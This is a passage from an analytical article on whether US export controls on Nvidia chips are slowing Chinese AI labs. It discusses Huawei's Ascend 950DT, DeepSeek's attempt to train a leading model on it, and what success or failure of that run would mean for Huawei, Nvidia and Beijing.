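Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to do the hard work of making Ascend usable. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up but agrees that the controls push more work onto Ascend, which could help improve it. DeepSeek's September libraries are the clearest example so far. The budget changes at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also directly followed a US restriction. Graylin adds that successful workarounds tend to last, while Washington can revise its controls at any time.

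Supporters of export controls can argue that China would have built a rival to Nvidia anyway. Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before the US cut China off from Nvidia's best chips. In 2026 Beijing held back H200 imports that Washington had approved, so more American sales might not have kept China dependent on Nvidia.

This argument explains Beijing's aims better than the companies' behaviour. In 2025 DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when Ascend failed, despite official encouragement to use Huawei's chips. ByteDance and Tencent turned to Nvidia's H200s when they could. Without US export controls, state policy would probably have produced a Huawei platform that leading companies used as little as possible. The controls probably did speed up the work on Ascend, but Beijing's import restrictions are now speeding it up too.

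#### The case that the shortage shows success

Supporters of the export controls point out that Chinese companies have far less computing power than they want. Liang considers this shortfall the biggest gap between China and the US. The memory shortage that limits the 950DT is partly a result of the December 2024 controls, and SMIC's older machines keep Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip equivalent to the H200 in 2028, which supporters take as a sign that the controls are delaying China's progress.

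At a House hearing in January, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses did not think China was about to overtake the US in AI, but warned that wider access to American chips would help it.

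The best objection is that a shortage of chips does not necessarily mean a large gap in capability. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro was only three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. Chinese companies have responded to the shortage with designs that need less computation, which US controls cannot take away. Part of the shortage is also Beijing's choice, since hundreds of thousands of licensed chips had not been delivered.

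Supporters of the controls have a good answer to the efficiency argument. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too, on far more chips. Computing power also determines how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve, and benchmark scores don't measure either. But if supporters are right, the gap in capability should grow as American clusters do. If it stays at a few months through 2027, the case for the controls will look much weaker.

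Graylin himself says the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". He thinks the controls hinder Chinese companies at the frontier, but that these companies have adapted so thoroughly that further tightening would achieve less. If the November rule does stretch Moonshot's release cycle to a year or more, that would count against his view by showing that tighter controls can still have a large effect.

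Several people Graylin met in China also argued that the chip shortage makes AI less safe, because companies with few chips cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in getting more chips. Graylin also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations, so they might use additional chips for larger models rather than more testing.

| Evidence to watch for | Favours critics of the controls | Favours supporters |
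|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese labs choose when they can also buy Nvidia's | Ascend, even for pre-training | Nvidia for the main training run |
| Gap between the best Chinese and American models | stays at a few months | grows with American clusters |
| Time between major Chinese releases | about six months | a year or more |
| Huawei's output once foreign memory runs out | grows quickly | stays near 1 million H100-equivalents a year |

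V5 will provide only part of this evidence. A good V5 trained on Ascend would support critics of the export controls, but if it arrived a year late or was much smaller than DeepSeek wanted, supporters could reasonably cite the delay or the size as evidence that the controls had worked.

### If the run succeeds

If the run succeeded, other Chinese labs would know that the Ascend 950 can sustain large-scale pre-training, probably in FP8, which no public result has yet shown. They would benefit more if DeepSeek also published its backward kernels and its methods for handling failures. A lab whose models use a different kind of attention would still have to write its own kernels, but if something went wrong while it moved to Ascend, it could be more confident that the hardware was not at fault.

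Those labs would also compete for the same chips. If Huawei makes about 500,000 950DTs in 2027 and a project of Kimi K3's size needs 50,000 to 100,000 of them for much of a year, the entire output would support five to ten such projects and leave none for serving users. In practice, only a few Chinese companies could follow DeepSeek soon.

The plan would not increase Huawei's chip sales much at first, because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. It could charge more for them, and a proven training system would make it easier to win customers abroad once it has chips to spare. A full training run would also expose faults that inference does not. Huawei could fix software problems quickly, but it has to settle a chip's design long before launch, so hardware changes would probably have to wait for the Ascend 970 or later.

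Nvidia has few mainland sales left to lose. It has more at stake in the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and in any future reopening of the Chinese market. Today an H200 is about twice as fast as a 950DT, which could justify moving a training program back to CUDA. The 960DT is supposed to match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory speed. If Huawei delivers it in volume and DeepSeek has shown that Ascend can train a leading model, the chips that Washington now allows would offer Chinese labs much less, and Nvidia would need permission to sell something stronger.

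### If it fails

The consequences of a failure would depend on its cause. If DeepSeek had enough chips but the training loss kept becoming unstable, other labs would probably keep pre-training on whatever Nvidia chips they could get and use Ascend for inference and post-training. If the chips worked but too few arrived or they came too late, labs could still trust the platform, and the failure would confirm that memory supply is the main limit.

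A failure would hurt labs more than the R2 failure hurt DeepSeek in 2025, because renting Nvidia chips abroad has since become harder. Some would train smaller models or release new ones less often, and smuggled chips would become more valuable. Beijing would have to choose between admitting more H200s to keep its companies competitive and protecting Huawei's market for longer.

Huawei could still sell its chips for inference, but customers would have less reason to pay for the 950DT's fast links. Huawei would also lose its best chance to show that Ascend can train a leading model. Nvidia would gain only if both governments allowed more sales. DeepSeek would probably try again, as it reportedly decided to do with smaller models after the R2 failure.
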